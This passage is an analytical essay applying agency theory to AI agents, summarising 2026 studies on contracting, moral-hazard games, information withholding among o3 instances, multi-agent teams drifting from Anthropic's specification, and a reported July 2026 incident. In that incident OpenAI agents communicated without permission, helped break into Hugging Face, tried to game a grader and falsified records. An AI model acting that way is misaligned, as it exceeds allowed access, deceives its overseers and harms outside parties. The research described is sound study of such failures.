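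The standard theory works better for a company that sells the services of an AI agent. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, consider a customer who can judge the quality of an answer but cannot see which model produced it or how many tokens (pieces of text) the model spent on reasoning. A seller paid a fixed price gains by using a cheap model and keeping its reasoning short, while one paid by the token gains by letting the model reason for too long.

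Sreenivas and Larson therefore study a contract that gives the seller a share *α* of the answer's value. Quality rises with the number of tokens but levels off at a maximum. If *τ* is the smallest share at which the seller would do any work, then

quality ÷ maximum quality = 1 − *τ*/*α*,

and the share that leaves the customer with the most is the square root of *τ*. If *τ* is 0.04, the customer should offer 20 percent, and quality reaches 80 percent of the maximum. It would be efficient for the seller to work until quality reached 96 percent, but persuading it to do so would require giving it the whole value. With two models available, a larger share can also lead the seller to switch from the cheap model to the better one.

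Sreenivas and Larson measured how accuracy rises with tokens in real models, then let simple learning programs choose the contracts and the responses. The programs settled close to the values the theory predicted, which is evidence that it can describe such a market. But no language model chose how hard to work in these tests. The conflict in payoffs was between the seller and the customer, so it would exist even if the AI system had no aims of its own.

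### Help that costs the helper

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant 2026) tests how language models respond to a conflict, using a game based on Holmström's team model, in which each member receives only part of what his effort produces. Two agents each choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can either give up points to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe and post a warning, or do a small job of its own worth 0.35 points.

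In one version, a program plays the partner, and a check always earns the pair 1 point to divide. If the tested agent's share of this point is *α* and the check costs it *k*, then

gain from helping = *α* − 0.35 − *k*.

With a share of 40 percent and a cost of 0.10, the agent loses 0.05 by helping, although the pair gains more than half a point. Malenfant had each model make 3,015 decisions with different shares and costs. The table shows how often three of the models helped when they were close to breaking even.

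| Model | Helping loses 0.05 | Helping breaks even | Helping gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

Sol stopped helping almost exactly where its payoff turned negative. The share at which it switched differed from the prediction by 0.013 on average. Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, helped in 97.9 percent of the cases where it lost by helping. Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3 percent of such cases, but in only 15 percent of those with a loss of 0.05, so its willingness to help did not simply decline as the loss grew.

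Fable and Opus always correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff, so arithmetic mistakes do not explain these differences. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

The results changed in the full game, where the partner was another AI agent instead of a program. If its partner is going to check, an agent in this game does better by skipping its own check once the cost of checking exceeds 0.15, but two checks are better for the pair until the cost reaches 0.30. Fable, which had almost always helped in the isolated test, checked 56 percent of the time when checking was free and only 6 percent at a cost of 0.15. Sol, which had followed its own payoff in the isolated test, now came closer to following the pair's, checking 99 percent of the time at 0.15 and still 70 percent at 0.30.

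Malenfant also automatically rewrote the agents' instructions to raise their scores. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the pair's success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent, while the share of decisions in which an agent checked fell from 51 percent to 0.3 percent. The new instructions relied on the most attractive option in the game always being the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5 percent in one version and to zero in another. A principal who saw only the first results would have concluded that the agents had learned to warn each other.

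### Help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether slack has causes other than conflicting payoffs by checking whether instances of the same model always help each other when help is free. In each group of ten instances, the researchers divided 100 pieces of information among the instances and gave each one two tasks at a time. Each task required four pieces. An instance could look up who held a piece, ask for it, and send pieces to others. Sending was free, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers instructed every instance to maximize the whole group's revenue.

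A task takes two rounds when everyone cooperates, one to collect the information and one to hand in the result. Over 20 rounds, the group can therefore complete about

10 instances × 2 tasks × 10 = 200 tasks.

A simple program completed 204 by always asking, sending and submitting promptly. Ten instances of OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17 percent as many, and ten instances of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, or 79 percent as many.

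A group might do badly because its members withhold information or because they fail to ask for what they need. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, a program made all the requests and the instances only had to answer them, so poor results suggested unwillingness. Poor results suggested incompetence in the other condition, where a program answered every request and the instances only had to ask and submit.

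| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

(The figures are percentages of the 204 tasks that the program completed.)

Gemini 2.5 Flash was cooperative but not competent at the tasks. Instances of o3 could do the work, completing 95 percent of the tasks when requests for information were answered automatically, but they did not give each other the information. Yadav and colleagues read thousands of the instances' private notes and found that some had deliberately withheld it. A small bonus for sending information greatly improved cooperation in competent models that withheld it, such as o3, while explicit instructions to ask, send and submit roughly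 doubled the output of less competent models.

The method has a weakness, because automating the requests should only make the work easier, yet o3-mini did much worse with automation. When its instances wrote their own requests, they received truthful answers to 95 percent of them, so o3-mini was not generally unwilling to help. Perhaps the automatic requests were so numerous that they confused it. The evidence of unwillingness is stronger for o3, whose output was low with or without automation.

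The experiment used 2025 models, and later ones may behave differently. But it shows that shared weights are not enough to make instances cooperate. Some instances of o3 acted as if they were competing, even though the payoffs gave them no reason to and their instructions gave them a common goal.

### What prompted payoffs can reveal

The payoffs in these experiments are only words in an agent's prompt (its instructions), and the agent cannot spend the points it earns. An agent that stops helping when its points run out may be selfish, or it may be doing what it thinks the person who wrote the prompt wants.

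These two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about slack. If the principal wants the agent to maximize its own score, Sol followed its instructions in Malenfant's isolated test and Fable did not. If the principal wants the pair to do well, Fable was the faithful agent. The points each model earned therefore do not show which one had more slack.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, show how much a single sentence in the prompt can matter. Six players start with 40 units each and may contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund falls short of 120 units, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*. A player who pays a fair share ends up with 20 units when the others do the same. If nobody pays anything, each player can expect to keep

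40 × (1 − *p*).

Paying nothing is therefore better for the group when the risk is below 50 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, for example, each player keeps 36 units on average by paying nothing and 20 by paying a fair share.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models in games played by six instances of the same model. Four of the models contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

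When the researchers added to the prompt that only the player's own final cash mattered, most models gave less in the games without risk. Making the wording more neutral did not have this effect. The contributions in the original games therefore came more from a habit of paying an equal share than from calculation, and the models partly gave up that habit when given an explicit goal.

Stating a payoff in the prompt can show whether a model understands an incentive and whether it acts on that incentive in that setting. To infer a lasting aim, a researcher would need to see the same behavior under different wordings, partners and games. Fable almost always helped in one of Malenfant's games but rarely in another, so its generosity does not establish a lasting aim.

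### Teams that lose the rules

A team can misbehave because information gets lost, even when no member gains from the misbehavior. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents running the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which publishes a specification of how its Claude models should behave. They chose 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution conflicted with rules like those in the specification.

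In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to advise a client on problems drawn from cases in which US agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted to expand and raise its profits, as Countrywide Financial had tried to do through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software, one program to recommend news articles and another to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

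With Claude Opus 4.1, teams met the business goals better than single agents did but followed the specification less closely. The table shows the average team score minus the average single-agent score, where scores range from 0 to 1. For the software tasks, the rules score measures how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

| Task | Business goal, Opus 4.1 | Rules, Opus 4.1 | Business goal, Opus 4.5 | Rules, Opus 4.5 |
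|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more consultancy tasks than teams did, and the graders gave refusals a perfect score for following the rules. But refusals accounted for only about 22 percent of the gap. Because the main grader was an AI model, Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them. These raters gave the single agents' proposals an average score of 0.72 and the teams' proposals 0.38.

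The researchers trace much of the gap to how teams divide their work. A manager agent splits the task into parts, and any rule it does not write into a part tends to get lost. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting profits, contributed without considering them. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a model's predictions alone.

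A team could also lose information that a member had tried to pass on. When agents in the consultancy objected to a proposal or refused to work on it, the others stopped emailing them and finished without them. In one software team, an agent asked a colleague to approve a plan that maximized misinformation, and the colleague approved it even though its own design was more balanced. Simple forms of review did not eliminate these failures.

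This slack differs from that of division heads who pad their budgets, because no agent had anything to gain from ignoring the rules. The client got what it asked for, but the teams broke the developer's specification, and their proposals would have harmed other people.

The gap was similarly large in Claude Sonnet 4, but it nearly vanished in Opus 4.5 except in news recommendation, where it was as large as before. Shen and colleagues did not find the same gap in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on following the rules even when it worked alone, though the rules were mainly Anthropic's. Teams of GPT-5-mini struggled with basics such as formatting emails correctly. All 12 tasks contained a conflict between profit and the rules, so the results do not show how often teams would break rules in ordinary work.

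Closer supervision within the team might help, but Jensen and Meckling's definition of agency costs implies that supervision is itself a cost. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, had four instances of a small OpenAI model make soup together in a video game. In some games, one instance had secret instructions to misbehave, for example by leaving ingredients on tables far from where the others needed them. Its teammates nearly always named it eventually, but they often failed to recover. Many of their complaints named the instance without explaining what had gone wrong.

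Heo and colleagues then told the agents to identify whoever was causing a problem. This instruction helped against the most harmful kind of misbehavior, but it reduced the number of soups served by teams without a bad member by 37.5 percent. A principal should therefore demand this much vigilance only if bad teammates are common or do a lot of damage.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents at OpenAI cooperated against the company's wishes. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity exercises and intended to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate without permission and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to help break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

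The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They report that about 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model and about 5 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol.

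Unintended design flaws made many of the exercises impossible. Agents given an impossible exercise looked for a way to get a passing grade anyway. They expected an automatic grader to read the records of their work, and most of those that joined the break-in hoped to learn how the grader worked.

Each agent had its own exercise to pass, but many shared their discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves. Some risked their own exercises to gather information for the group. One agent hesitated, then agreed to end its run so that others could learn from what happened, even though it still had a very large budget for further work. Another tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to do, and apparently went ahead after a teammate pressed it.

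These sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many of the volunteers had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so they gave up almost nothing by helping. One agent that thought it could still pass canceled an experiment that might have made it fail. But a volunteer whose run ended could not use what the others learned from it, so its own payoff doesn't explain why it helped.

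The agents also fell short of acting as one in some ways. They duplicated each other's work and sometimes overwrote it. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name, and some agents then began signing their messages to prove who had written them.

The agents were much more united in their goal than in their methods. Many wrote in their reasoning that the break-in was outside their assigned task, but few held back for that reason. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of those agents tried to.

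The main cause seems to have been a shared wrong goal, since the agents pursued a passing grade instead of doing the exercises in the permitted way. Lost information made matters worse. According to the investigators, OpenAI did not use a grader that read the agents' records, so much of the effort to deceive such a grader was pointless. Each agent had its own exercise, but conflicting payoffs did little to restrain them. Instances can therefore act together while departing from their principal's goals, as Bostrom's argument about copies allows. They did not need identical weights, since instances of two different models took part.

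The investigation has important limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could study and could remove confidential information from their report. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but received free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by the report's conclusions.

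The investigators could not run the research model that did most of the work. They had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them incomplete, and agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent. The records came from agents involved in the unauthorized communication or the break-in, so they are weak evidence about the many thousands that were not. It is also unclear why the agents were helpful. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. This training may have mattered more than their being copies, but the investigators did not examine it.

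The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on instances of Sol to analyze it, even though Sol was one of the models involved. These instances made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. Their position was much like that of the principal in Tirole's model, who has to rely on a supervisor who may side with the workers.
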